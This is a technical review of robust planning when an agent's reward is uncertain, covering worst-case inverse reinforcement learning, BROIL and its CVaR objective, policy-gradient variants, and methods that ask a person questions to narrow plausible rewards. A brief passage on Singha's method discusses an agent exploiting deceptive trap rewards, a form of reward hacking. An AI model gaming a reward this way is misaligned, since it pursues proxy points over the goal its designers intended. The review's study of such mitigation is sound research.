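Taking the minimum reward separately at each step ignores the limits that an expert's choices place on the total. Suppose an expert crosses one cell of gravel and one of sand, although a detour would have lost only 4 points. With ε = 0, crossing both cells loses at most 4 points in total. If each weight can range from −4 to 0, either gravel or sand could lose the full 4 points, but not both. A stepwise planner nevertheless subtracts 4 points for each, so it would accept a detour that loses 6 points to avoid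 crossing them.

In Lavaland, the stepwise minimum helped because a small batch of samples might not include a reward under which several terrains were bad at once. That reason doesn't apply here, since the opponent searches all of W. The two kinds of minimum also give the same result for any feature whose weight isn't constrained by evidence, and the gridworld test is about such a feature.

### The fifth terrain

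The expert's 10-by-10 grid had four terrains in equal shares and a target worth 10. The terrain weights in the reported comparison were −0.5, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.1, ε was 0.5 and the discount factor was 0.95. The agent then had to cross a 50-by-50 grid in which a fifth terrain covered a fifth of the cells. A baseline planner received the correct weights for the four familiar terrains and a random weight between −1 and 0 for the fifth.

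Over 100 runs with the same expert policy, the maximin agent never entered the fifth terrain, while the baseline often crossed it. The maximin agent divided its time among the other four terrains much as the expert had. In a variant where 10 percent of moves went in a random direction, the maximin agent kept farther from the fifth terrain but still entered it occasionally, though much less often than the baseline.

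The agent avoids the fifth terrain because of how W is defined. No policy in the small grid can reach that terrain, so its weight drops out of every inequality and may take any value from −1 to 1. In the large grid, a policy that spends μ₅ discounted steps there loses exactly μ₅ in the worst case. A designer could get the same behavior by assigning a weight of −1 to every unseen feature and using W only for the others. The result confirms that the program works as intended, but the expert's behavior had no influence on how the agent treats the fifth terrain.

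The baseline is weak because its random weight makes the fifth terrain the best of the five in one run out of ten and the worst in half. A planner that averaged over the same range would use −0.5, equal to the worst familiar terrain, and would mostly avoid the fifth. But if it averaged over the full range from −1 to 1, it would value the fifth terrain at 0, above the true weights of all four familiar ones, and would probably seek it out. Maximin's apparent advantage over averaging therefore depends on the range of weights, which the designer chooses.

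Huang and colleagues thought a direct comparison with apprenticeship learning was impossible because, as far as they knew, apprenticeship learning needs the same environment for training and testing. However, the Lavaland planner had already used training feature counts as a reference point in new environments. The expert's count for the fifth terrain is zero, so a relative version of the rule, which subtracts the expert's counts, would still have a worst-case loss of μ₅ and the same penalty for crossing that terrain.

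The test doesn't measure what the agent lost by avoiding the fifth terrain. The comparison does not specify an intended value for that terrain, so readers can't tell whether the agent was right to go around it. Four-fifths of the cells were familiar, so a way around was probably easy to find. Huang and colleagues also kept only maps on which planning could reach the target under every reward in W, which excludes maps where caution might have kept the agent from reaching the target.

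### Two blocks beside a cart

The second experiment includes an unfamiliar feature that earns points. In cart-pole, a standard control task, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point for each step it survives. Huang and colleagues added two blocks to the track. Each step at the blue block, just left of center, loses the cart 2 points, and each step at the yellow block, farther to the right, earns it 2. The agent is not given either value.

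Expert A learned the task with only the blue block present, and expert B with only the yellow one. Both kept to the right. An agent shown only expert A stayed in a narrow range slightly right of center and avoided both blocks. When shown both experts, it used a wider range that extended farther right, over the yellow block.

The change follows from the definition of W. Suppose expert B spends n discounted steps at the yellow block and could have balanced the pole just as long elsewhere. If the block's weight is v, staying away would have gained −vn points. This gain can be at most ε, so v ≥ −ε/n. The longer B stays at the block, the closer this lower bound gets to zero.

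But this never raises the limit above zero. To show that the block is valuable, B would have to give up more than ε points of known reward to reach it. So a worst-case agent can learn from B that the yellow block is nearly harmless without learning that it is worth seeking out.

Avoiding the yellow block could greatly reduce an agent's reward. Expert B averaged more than 1,000 points in episodes of about 500 steps, so roughly half of its reward came from the block. Huang and colleagues report how much time the maximin agents spent at each position, but not how much reward they earned.

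### The zero reward and the margin

Multiplying a reward by a number c between 0 and 1 also multiplies the expert's shortfall by c, so every scaled-down version of a plausible reward is also plausible. Huang and colleagues use this to extend their second algorithm to approximate planners. At c = 0, every policy is worth 0, so no policy can have a worst case above 0, however good the expert was.

If the agent can wait somewhere with no active features, waiting is worth 0 under every reward in W, and no other policy has a better worst case. Adding the zero reward to the two-route example lowers the routes' worst values from 70 and 90 to 0, so the rule no longer ranks one above the other.

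The experiments presumably avoid this problem by fixing part of the reward. The target's value of 10 lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and the point for surviving a step of cart-pole doesn't depend on either block. With such a value fixed, the opponent can't scale the whole reward down to zero. The designers then have to be sure of that value, since it gives the agent its reason to do the task.

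Kim and colleagues exclude the zero reward by requiring rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1. This still allows a constant reward, which is consistent with any demonstrator's behavior and makes all policies equally good. They treat this as an obstacle to choosing a useful reward. It would also limit what absolute maximin can guarantee, because no policy's worst-case value could exceed the value every policy has under the constant reward.

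For planning, Lazzati and Metelli use regret instead. Every policy has zero regret under the zero reward, and scaling a reward down makes regret smaller. Neither the zero reward nor a scaled-down reward can be the worst case unless every policy is equally good under all the plausible rewards, so they don't affect the choice of policy.

The margin ε is in the same units as total reward, so the gridworld's margin of 0.5 equals one undiscounted step on the worst familiar terrain. A larger margin allows more reward functions, so it can lower a policy's worst-case total reward but never raise it. The gridworld expert was optimal, so a margin of zero would have been valid apart from errors in estimating the expert's feature expectations. Huang and colleagues report results only for a margin of 0.5.

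Changing ε would not have changed the penalty on the fifth terrain, because only the range of allowed weights limits that weight. If weights could go down to −10, the worst-case penalty for each step there would be ten times as large. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* raises a related objection to worst-case methods, that it is unclear what bias a particular bound introduces. It recommends planning with an average over the set instead.

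When the demonstrators' skill is unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning ε by starting with a mild value and lowering it gradually while monitoring performance and constraint violations. With a worst-case planner, lowering ε too far also risks removing the intended reward from W, so that the guarantee no longer covers it. Tests in familiar environments might not reveal the mistake, because a less cautious agent may well earn more there.

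## Between the average and the worst case: Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning

Brown and colleagues object that a pure worst-case rule ignores how much is at stake. A car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road should slow down or change lanes. Much less is at stake when a cleaning robot encounters an unfamiliar patch of red flooring, but maximin makes the robot just as cautious. It may refuse to cross in case the patch is lava. Even in dangerous settings, a planner that considers only unlikely disasters can behave absurdly, like a car that never merges onto a busy highway. Brown and colleagues also reject planning for the average reward, because the resulting policy may do very badly under rewards that are still quite plausible. Their method, Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning (BROIL), lets the designer choose a balance between average and worst-case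 performance.

### Averaging over the bad cases

BROIL measures risk by conditional value at risk (CVaR). A policy has a value under each sampled reward function, and each reward function has a probability. CVaR at level α is the probability-weighted average of these values over the worst 1 − α of the probability mass. At α = 0.95, for example, it is the average over the worst 5 percent.

The two-route example shows how CVaR behaves. The long route is worth −4 under every reward. In case one, the shortcut is worth −1, −2 or −22, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. In case two, the shortcut is worth 18 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1.

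| α | Share of cases averaged | Shortcut, case one | Shortcut, case two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | −3.5 | 15.7 |
| 0.5 | Worst 50 percent | −6 | 13.4 |
| 0.8 | Worst 20 percent | −12 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 or more | Worst 10 percent or less | −22 | −5 |

In case one, the worst 20 percent consists of the 10 percent chance of −22 and another 10 percent at −2, which average −12. A planner with α = 0.8 therefore avoids the shortcut in case one and takes it in case two. A maximin planner avoids it in both cases, as does a CVaR planner with α of at least 0.9.

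With N equally likely samples, CVaR equals the minimum when 1 − α is 1/N or less. Once N exceeds 1/(1 − α), CVaR, unlike the Lavaland planner, doesn't become more cautious as the batch grows. At α = 0.95 it averages the worst 5 percent whether there are 2,000 samples or 20,000, so the designer sets the level of caution directly by choosing α. CVaR can't account for a disaster that none of the samples include.

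A simpler measure, value at risk, gives only the boundary of the bad cases. At α = 0.8, the value at risk of the shortcut in case one is −2, and it would still be −2 if the terrain penalty were 2,000 points instead of 20. Brown and colleagues reject value at risk for this reason and because finding the policy that optimizes it is computationally intractable in general.

### The objective and the linear program

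BROIL maximizes a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR:

$$\max_\pi\ \ \lambda\, E[v] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[v]$$

At λ = 1 this is the expected-reward planner, and at λ = 0 only the bad cases count. So α determines which cases are bad, and λ determines how much the rest matter. With α at 0.9, a planner that uses CVaR alone avoids both shortcuts, but with any λ between about 0.05 and 0.97, the planner avoids the shortcut in case one and takes it in case two.

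To turn this into a linear program, Brown and colleagues use a standard formula for CVaR that also works for a finite set of samples:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[v] = \max_\sigma\ \Big[\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i \max(0,\ \sigma - v_i)\Big]$$

σ is a threshold, and only rewards under which the policy scores below σ contribute to the sum. In case one with α = 0.8, the best threshold is −2. Only the score of −22 is below it, by 20 points, and that score has probability 0.1, so the formula gives −2 − 5 × (0.1 × 20) = −12, as in the table.

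As in LPAL, the program chooses visit counts x instead of a policy, and every v_i is linear in those counts. A new variable z_i stands for the shortfall under reward i:

$$\max_{x,\,\sigma,\,z}\ \ \lambda\sum_i p_i v_i + (1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big) \quad\text{such that}\quad z_i \ge \sigma - v_i,\ \ z_i \ge 0$$

The visit counts must also meet the same conditions as in LPAL. The program solves a 60-by-60 gridworld in about two minutes on a laptop, not counting the time to sample the rewards.

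BROIL has an absolute version, with v_i = w_i · μ(π), and a relative version, with v_i = w_i · (μ(π) − μ_E), which Brown and colleagues call baseline regret.

### When to repair a machine

The first experiment uses no demonstrations, only a prior over costs. A factory machine passes through four states as it ages, and in each state the factory can replace parts or do nothing. The cost of replacement follows a normal distribution. The cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution with a low mean and a long tail of very high costs, and the tail grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions and set α to 0.99, so CVaR is the average over the worst 20.

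At λ = 1 the policy never repairs the machine, because doing nothing costs less on average in every state. At λ = 0 it always repairs in the last state and sometimes, at random, in the second and third. Randomizing makes sense because the costs of repairing and of doing nothing are both uncertain, and mixing the two actions leaves the policy less exposed to either cost being very high.

Intermediate values of λ gave policies between these two. Brown and colleagues report that giving up a small amount of expected return greatly improved CVaR. The danger here comes from a prior with a long tail of high costs, unlike the symmetric priors used in Lavaland. If that prior is right, repairing still loses money on average. We can't tell from the experiment whether the protection is worth it, because that depends on what a very high cost would do to the factory.

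Owning many machines would not remove this risk. Bad luck with individual machines evens out over a large factory, but a mistaken estimate of what neglect costs applies to all of them. A factory with many machines could learn the cost by neglecting one first, but BROIL's plan doesn't include such experiments.

### The same caution, opposite routes

The second experiment uses a small grid of red and white cells with an exit at the bottom right. A single demonstration reaches the exit over white cells only, which suggests that red is worse than white but not by how much. It doesn't show what to do from the cells at the top right, where the shortest way out crosses red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior and set α to 0.95.

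With λ = 0, the absolute version takes the shortcut through a red cell, while the relative version avoids red cells. Both use the same posterior, α and λ, so the difference comes from the reference point.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the agent can leave over four white cells, or take a shortcut over one white cell and one red. The demonstration crossed four white cells. Two rewards remain plausible, and the worst case is simply the lower of the two values:

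| Reward per cell | Long route | Shortcut | Long route minus demonstration | Shortcut minus demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White −0.6, red −0.8 | −2.4 | −1.4 | 0 | +1 |
| White −0.28, red −0.96 | −1.12 | −1.24 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Worst case | −2.4 | −1.4 | 0 | −0.12 |

On the absolute measure, the first reward is the worst case for both routes because it penalizes every cell heavily, so the agent does best by crossing as few cells as possible, even if one is red. Subtracting the demonstrator's return removes most of the penalty for white cells, since the demonstrator incurred it too. The shortcut's worst case is then the second reward, under which red is much worse than white, so the agent stays on white.

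Brown and colleagues explain their results in the same way. The absolute policy has to do well under reward functions that penalize white cells and penalize red cells only slightly more. For the relative policy, entering red cells is risky because the demonstrator never entered them.

The relative version's choice of route depends on the demonstration's length as well as the color of its cells. If the demonstrator had started closer to the exit and crossed only three white cells, the relative worst cases would be −0.6 for the long route and −0.4 for the shortcut, and the relative version would take the shortcut too. A designer who uses a demonstration as the reference point may not expect its starting position to affect how the agent treats red cells.

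The experiment has no intended reward, so neither route is correct. As λ rises, the relative version avoids red cells less strongly, and at λ = 1, where the planner maximizes expected reward, it takes a shortcut through them. The absolute version also enters this doubtful terrain at its most cautious setting.

### Why LPAL wandered

Brown and colleagues also ran LPAL and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the same grid. LPAL avoided the red cells but moved erratically and was often slow to reach the exit.

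The version of LPAL in this test was not the original one, which requires nonnegative weights. Brown and colleagues wanted to infer from the demonstration which features are good, so they allowed weights of either sign. The objective then becomes

$$\max_\pi\ -\max_j\ \big|\mu_j(\pi) - \mu_{E,j}\big|$$

which tells the agent to match the demonstrator's total for each feature, in line with Syed's result for features of unknown sign. The demonstration contains a certain discounted amount of white and no red. An agent that starts nearer the exit and walks straight out collects too little white, so it has to spend extra time on white cells first. Leaving sooner is better under any reward that makes white cells costly, but LPAL's opponent may also choose a reward that makes them valuable, however unlikely the demonstration makes it.

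The maximum-entropy method also tries to match the demonstrator's feature totals while keeping its actions as random as possible. It sometimes crossed red and sometimes moved away from the exit.

BROIL did better than both other methods on average return and CVaR, measured relative to the demonstrator. This was bound to happen, because the linear program finds the best available combinations of average return and CVaR on the 2,000 rewards sampled from the posterior, and Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on those same samples. The comparison shows that matching feature totals is a poor way to plan under this posterior, but it doesn't show that BROIL would serve the demonstrator better. They also caution that the method doesn't guarantee safety and that its policies may not look safe to a person.

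### Training a neural network with the same objective

The linear program needs a finite list of states and a model of how actions change them. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements by training a neural network through trial and error. Their algorithm, PG-BROIL, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
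2. Score every trajectory under every sampled reward, and average the scores to estimate each v_i.
3. Find the best threshold σ by trying each v_i in the CVaR formula.
4. Adjust the network's parameters θ in the direction

$$\sum_i p_i\Big(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[v_i \le \sigma]\Big)\nabla_\theta v_i$$

The indicator **1**[v_i ≤ σ] is 1 for rewards under which the policy currently does badly and 0 for the others. Every reward has some influence through λ, and the indicator gives more to those under which the policy does badly. Scoring trajectories under many rewards takes extra computation but no extra experience in the environment.

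Javed and colleagues first tested the algorithm with priors they wrote themselves. In one test, a cart on a track balances a pole and receives a reward equal to its position times an unknown number b, which takes seven evenly spaced values from −1 to 0.2. Positions left of center are negative, so moving left yields a positive reward on average but a negative one if b is 0.2. As λ fell, the policy's average return fell and its CVaR improved.

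### A point mass and a gray region

The second test with a written prior shows a weakness of the training method. A point-shaped robot has to reach a goal, and its reward falls with its distance from the goal. A gray region lies in the way, and each step inside it changes the reward by an unknown amount b:

| b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

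(The published formula subtracts b, which would make positive values a penalty. The accompanying text describes the region as favorable on average, with a mean b of +5, so b must be a bonus.)

With α at 0.96, the worst 4 percent of cases all lie within the 5 percent chance of −500. CVaR therefore equals the minimum, and only λ can reduce its influence on the plan. The robot drove straight through the gray region at high λ, partly avoided the region at 0.45, and took a longer path almost entirely outside it at low λ.

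The policy trained with λ = 0 had both a lower expected return and a lower CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2. Setting λ = 0 maximizes CVaR alone, so an exact solution would have the highest CVaR of any policy, and training must have failed to find it. Javed and colleagues attribute the instability near λ = 0 to an excessive focus on the bad cases, probably through the indicator in the update.

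The indicator makes the update jump. At λ = 0, if any recorded trajectory enters the gray region, only the −500 reward counts and its total weight is 0.05/0.04 = 1.25. If none does, all five rewards give the same value, so all of them count and the total weight is 25. But at λ = 0.2 the weight jumps almost as much, from 1.2 to 20.2, so the jump can't be the whole explanation. Javed and colleagues also tried a smooth risk measure without the indicator and got similar results overall, although at λ = 0 and 0.2 the robot now cut through the edge of the gray region.

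In practice, then, setting λ to zero may produce a less safe policy than a slightly higher value would. The linear program doesn't have this problem, but it can't handle tasks like this one.

### Learning from a few preferences

Three further tests compare PG-BROIL with other imitation methods. In each, the agent sees a few pairs of demonstrations and is told which of each pair is better. Bayesian REX turns these preferences into a posterior over reward functions, which Javed and colleagues approximated with 20 samples. One of the other methods also uses Bayesian REX but maximizes the mean reward, which provides the comparison missing from the Lavaland experiment. The rest are behavioral cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions; GAIL and a risk-averse variant of it; and preference-based reinforcement learning, which fits a single reward function.

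In TrashBot, a robot should pick up trash in a white area and stay out of the gray border. In Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm should reach a target. A nearby region was never relevant in the demonstrations, but in the test environments it sometimes lies between the arm and the target.

| Test | Measure | PG-BROIL | Mean reward | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot | Pieces collected | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 3.4 ± 1.8 |
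| TrashBot | Steps in gray | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 1.2 ± 1.7 |
| Reacher | Steps in uncertain region | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 2.1 ± 1.2 |
| Reacher | Steps at target | 102.0 ± 60.5 | 94.5 ± 70.1 | 94.5 ± 70.1 |

The spreads are one standard deviation. TrashBot used 10 random seeds and Reacher 3, with 100 test episodes per seed. Episodes lasted 100 steps in TrashBot and 200 in Reacher. λ was 0.8 for TrashBot and 0.15 for Reacher.

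The third test was the Atari game Boxing, where the score is the number of hits landed minus the number received. With λ = 0.3, PG-BROIL averaged 23.9 ± 13.5 over three seeds, while no other method averaged more than 1.7. The single fitted reward and the mean reward both put a high weight on landing hits and did not adequately account for the risk of being hit. Boxing is the clearest of the three results because the game's own score serves as the intended reward and counts hits both landed and received.

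**TrashBot** is harder to interpret. The preferred demonstrations spent more time in the white area, so many of the sampled reward functions reward the robot just for being there. The mean reward gives about equal weight to white ground and to trash. But some samples give white ground a negative weight, so a robot that only stays there does badly under them. PG-BROIL has to do reasonably well under these rewards too, so it seeks out the trash. Caution usually makes a robot less active, but in this case it has the opposite effect.

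But the mean reward also gives points for trash, and the trash lies in the white area. If a step that picks up trash still counts as a step on white ground, a perfect planner for the mean reward would collect as much trash as it could, without losing any reward. The rival's 1.6 pieces would then reflect a failure of training more than a fault in averaging. Javed and colleagues diagnose something similar in the method that fits a single reward, which gets stuck in a policy that mostly collects points for staying on white. PG-BROIL may have done better partly because its objective gave the network a clearer training signal.

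The figures for the gray border are also less reliable than they look. In an appendix, Javed and colleagues again report results for PG-BROIL after the same amount of training, but here it collects 9.2 ± 2.2 pieces of trash and takes 2.0 ± 5.9 steps in gray. PG-BROIL keeps its advantage in collecting trash, but 2.0 steps in gray is more than the 1.2 reported for the mean-reward method.

**Reacher** is the closest to Lavaland, because the agent knows nothing about one feature and the test also measures how well it does the task. PG-BROIL mostly stayed out of the uncertain region and spent about as long at the target as the mean-reward method, so its caution didn't measurably reduce its performance. With only three seeds and such wide spreads, the 7.5-step difference in time at the target is weak evidence that either method does better.

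The mean-reward method entered the region because the average weight on that feature happened to be positive. The demonstrations contained no information about the feature, and its sampled weights ranged from −1 to +1. With 20 samples, the average could easily have been negative, and the method would then have avoided the region. The test shows that averaging can send an agent into an unknown region because of sampling noise. It doesn't show that the region was bad, and in the version of Reacher with a written prior, the region had an 80 percent chance of carrying a bonus.

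### Choosing λ after seeing the results

For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report the best value of λ that they tried. They give no reason for choosing 0.15 in Reacher. The three values correspond to very different amounts of caution, especially once α and the number of samples are taken into account:

| Test | λ | α | Samples counted as bad | Their share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
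| TrashBot | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1 of 20 | 24 percent |
| Boxing | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2 of 20 | 73 percent |
| Reacher | 0.15 | 0.9 | 2 of 20 | 87 percent |

In TrashBot, CVaR is just the lowest of the 20 samples, so the objective is a mixture of the mean and a pure minimum.

Choosing the best λ after seeing the results favors the robust method over the mean-reward method, which has no λ to vary. If several values of λ perform equally well on average, the one with the luckiest runs looks best. The gaps in TrashBot and Boxing are too large for this luck alone to explain, but a designer who had to choose λ in advance should expect worse results than the published ones.

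Finding the best λ also required knowing the intended task, because the researchers compared values by trash collected or game score. An agent that is really uncertain about its reward has no such score. Brown and colleagues intended λ to express the user's tolerance for risk, and a user could set it on that basis without knowing the intended reward. In the later tests, however, λ is used as a tuning parameter, and nothing about picking up trash suggests 0.8 in advance.

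Javed and colleagues found that the other setting, α, had to be above 0.8 before λ made much difference to the agent's behavior. A stronger test would choose both settings on one group of tasks and then report results on another.

### Softened caution since 2025

Recent work has made CVaR easier to train, but mostly in the usual setting, where the reward is known and only the outcomes are uncertain. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a betting game in which a player starts with 16 tokens of known value and makes six bets, each with an 80 percent chance of winning. Betting everything each time gives the highest average, about 268 tokens, but the player loses everything 74 percent of the time.

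The standard training method for this kind of CVaR keeps only the worst trajectories, so when the target is the worst 5 percent, it discards 95 percent of its data. Mead and colleagues keep all the trajectories but cap their returns. They prove that, with the right cap, the best policy is the same as for CVaR. The proof requires only a distribution of values, so it should also apply to values under different sampled rewards. For a fixed threshold σ, maximizing the CVaR formula in BROIL is the same as capping each v_i at σ and maximizing the average.

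*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second objective, based on quantiles of the return, that can learn from every trajectory. PG-BROIL never discards trajectories, but it has a related weakness near λ = 0, where an action that increases the return under 19 of 20 reward functions gets almost no credit if it doesn't help under the worst one.

Starting training with little caution and increasing it gradually might reduce instability, but Mead and colleagues warn that the policy can get stuck near the incautious solution when the cautious one is very different. They were writing about risky outcomes, but lowering λ during training could cause the same problem. Training agents purely for the worst-case environment can also prevent learning altogether. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this, the agents didn't become competent in any environment.

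In other methods, the amount of caution depends on the evidence. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to a posterior over models of the environment, so the agent becomes less cautious as the posterior narrows. BROIL also becomes less cautious when its reward samples agree, because CVaR then approaches the mean. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), which learns from recorded data, uses the k lowest value estimates from a set of models, so the penalty is largest where the models disagree most. This avoids a hand-tuned penalty, though someone still has to choose k.

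Liu and colleagues keep a strict worst case but adjust the set of rewards it covers. Let J(π) be the policy's average proxy reward, scaled to have mean zero and variance one under the reference policy, and let D(π) be a measure of how far the policy's behavior departs from the reference policy's. The value under the worst reward that has correlation r with the proxy is then, apart from constants,

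$$r\,J(\pi) - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D(\pi) - J(\pi)^2}$$

At r = 1 the penalty disappears and the agent maximizes the proxy. The penalty has about half the weight of the proxy reward at r = 0.9 and about three times its weight at r = 0.3. So r plays much the same role as λ and is just as hard to choose, but it has a meaning outside the algorithm, since a designer could in principle estimate how well a proxy correlates with people's judgments. In the paper's experiments, the method had higher average reward and lower variance than an earlier penalty-based method over a wide range of correlations.

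Some results suggest that accounting for uncertainty matters more than how cautiously the agent treats it. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) tests three levels of caution about an uncertain model of the environment. In one comparison, a planner that relied on a single best estimate had an expected loss of 11.32. Averaging over the posterior reduced the loss to 10.27, and using CVaR at levels 0.5 and 0.9 reduced it only slightly further, to 10.26 and 10.23.

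However, averaging over rewards requires choosing a prior. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* shows that a common, supposedly neutral prior, which treats all rewards in a box as equally likely, makes some expert policies more likely than others before any evidence is observed. BROIL inherits any such bias because both its mean and its CVaR depend on the prior.

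A softer penalty doesn't guarantee a useful agent either. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with the disagreement among value estimates and among simulated human raters. In a 10-by-10 gridworld with three traps that give a deceptive reward, this cut trap visits over the last 100 episodes from about 4,290 to 274. Mean reward fell from 166 to 1.2. Singha describes the low reward as intentional, since the agent gives up the points from the traps. But the real goal is worth 10 points and a trap visit usually 4, so the remaining trap visits alone would bring in about 11 points per episode. Unless ordinary steps carried heavy penalties, an average of 1.2 means the agent rarely reached the goal.

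## Asking a person when the worst case rules out acting

A robot can ask its designers questions instead of avoiding everything unfamiliar. Each answer shrinks the set of plausible reward functions, and a worst-case planner may then accept a route it previously had to refuse. Several research groups have built versions of this method, which differ mainly in how the robot chooses its questions.

### What a question is worth

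In the first case of the two-route example, the long route is worth −4 and the shortcut is worth −2 + t, where t is +1, 0 or −20 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Suppose the robot can ask one yes-or-no question about t before it sets out, and the answer is always correct.

| Question | Information | Average gain, expected-reward planner | Average gain, maximin planner | Largest regret afterwards |
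|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is t at least +1? | 1 bit | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Is t at least −2? | 0.47 bits | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0 |

The first question splits the probabilities evenly, so its answer carries more information. But if the answer is "no", the robot still can't tell whether the terrain is harmless or terrible. The second question is more useful because the shortcut is better than the long route exactly when t is above −2.

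The maximin planner gains more from either question because its average is lower to begin with. But the maximin rule itself gives no reason to ask. The robot's worst case is −4 with or without a question, since the answer may be that the terrain is terrible. If asking reduces the reward at all, a robot that applies maximin to the decision to ask will not ask. (Asking does raise the worst case in some problems, such as the one where one road is worth 10 and the other 0, and the reward function determines which is which.) A cautious robot with a safe fallback therefore needs another criterion for choosing questions, even if it keeps maximin for choosing routes.

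Minimax regret can serve as that criterion. Without a question, the long route's largest regret is 3 points. The first question lowers this to 2 and the second to 0. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that get information from people, measures a question's value as the minimax regret of committing to a plan without asking it. The value is zero if one plan is best whatever the answer. The value also depends on what else the agent knows, so the benchmark computes it both for an agent that knows only the written records and for one that knows every other hidden fact.

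### Questions that reduce regret

The method of Regan and Boutilier, first published in 2009, starts with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. A question asks whether one of these rewards is at least b, where b is halfway between its bounds, so either answer halves the interval. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret, along with the rival policy and reward function that make its regret largest.
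2. For each action in each state, multiply the gap between the bounds by how often the robot's policy or the rival takes that action there, whichever is more often.
3. Ask about the action and state with the highest product.
4. Tighten the bound and repeat until the maximum regret is acceptable.

Regan and Boutilier also tested a maximin version, which counts only the maximin policy's visits. In the two-route example, that policy takes the long route and never crosses the terrain, so the terrain's product is zero and the robot never asks about it. Counting the rival policy's visits too makes the terrain a candidate for a question, because the rival takes the shortcut.

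They ran the procedure on 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. Maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was already near-optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions served to prove it. Planning with maximin led to much higher regret under the true reward and, except at the very start, a lower worst-case value, even though maximin optimizes worst-case value. The regret-based robot had asked more informative questions, so its worst case had improved more.

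A second test allocated computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The regret-based questions covered 12 percent of the unknown rewards, compared with just over 68 percent for the maximin version. The maximin version's problem in this task was therefore that it spread its questions over too many rewards, not the blind spot in the two-route example.

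Regret-based questions leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. In the random problems, the intervals still had 67.8 percent of their original total length at the end. This is efficient if the robot stays in one environment, but the unasked questions may matter in the next. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a regret bound for one set of options generally doesn't transfer to another, whereas an accurate estimate of the weights does. It also notes that this kind of elicitation bounds the regret after the person has answered, but doesn't limit the number of questions in advance.

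### When no permitted route reaches the goal

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) describes a robot with no safe fallback. It has to turn off a switch, but every route there has a side effect the person may object to, such as dirtying a carpet or moving a box. The robot treats each of these side effects as forbidden until the person permits it. This amounts to a worst-case rule with an unlimited penalty, so the robot can't do the task.

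The robot asks about one possible side effect at a time. It stops when it has permission for every side effect of at least one route, or when every route has a forbidden side effect. Suppose one route crosses carpets A and B, and the other crosses carpets A and C. The person has a 0.5 chance of permitting the robot to dirty A, and a 0.6 chance each for B and C. A robot that concentrates on the route most likely to be allowed asks about B or C first, and needs 2.24 questions on average. Asking about A first takes 1.7 on average, because a refusal rules out both routes.

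The best order changes if the chances are 0.9 for A and 0.1 each for B and C. Asking about B first takes 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 for asking about A first, because the fastest way to finish is usually to show that neither route is allowed.

Finding the best order of questions exactly becomes slow as the number of carpets grows, and with 14 carpets it took about 41 seconds per question. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed two approximations that score each question by how much its answer would help to find a safe route or to prove that none exists. Both came close to the minimum number of questions in 200 random layouts for each number of carpets.

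Two years earlier, Zhang, Durfee and Singh had studied a robot in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* that already has a slow but safe route and may ask the person one question about up to k features. The robot first discards features that no optimal route would change. It then picks the question with the smallest maximum regret, measured against the best question it could have asked. In 1,500 random layouts with 10 carpets, the advantage over random questions was greatest when many carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about only some of them. This comparison measured maximum regret, which the method is designed to minimize. A fairer test used expected regret, with a fixed probability that the person would permit each change. The method still did better than a faster, greedy alternative unless that probability was very high or very low.

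### Choosing among candidate rewards

Mindermann and colleagues choose questions by expected information instead of regret. In their flight-shopping example, the designer's reward doesn't specify how much she dislikes overnight flights. In the active version of inverse reward design, she chooses from a short list of proxy rewards. One might lead the assistant to a 6-dollar overnight flight and another to an 8-dollar daytime flight. If she picks the second, the assistant learns that avoiding a night flight is worth the extra 2 dollars to her. Neither flight is the best one available, so ordinary inverse reward design would not have compared them.

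The assistant updates its posterior after each answer, with the short list in place of the set of all possible proxies. The normalizing constant then has only a few terms. To select a list, the program maximizes

$$H[\tilde w \mid \text{list}] - E_w\big[H[\tilde w \mid \text{list},\, w]\big]$$

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term measures how unsure the program is about the designer's choice. The second is how unpredictable her choice would still be if the program knew the intended reward w. Subtracting it steers the program away from lists on which her answer would be close to a coin toss in any case.

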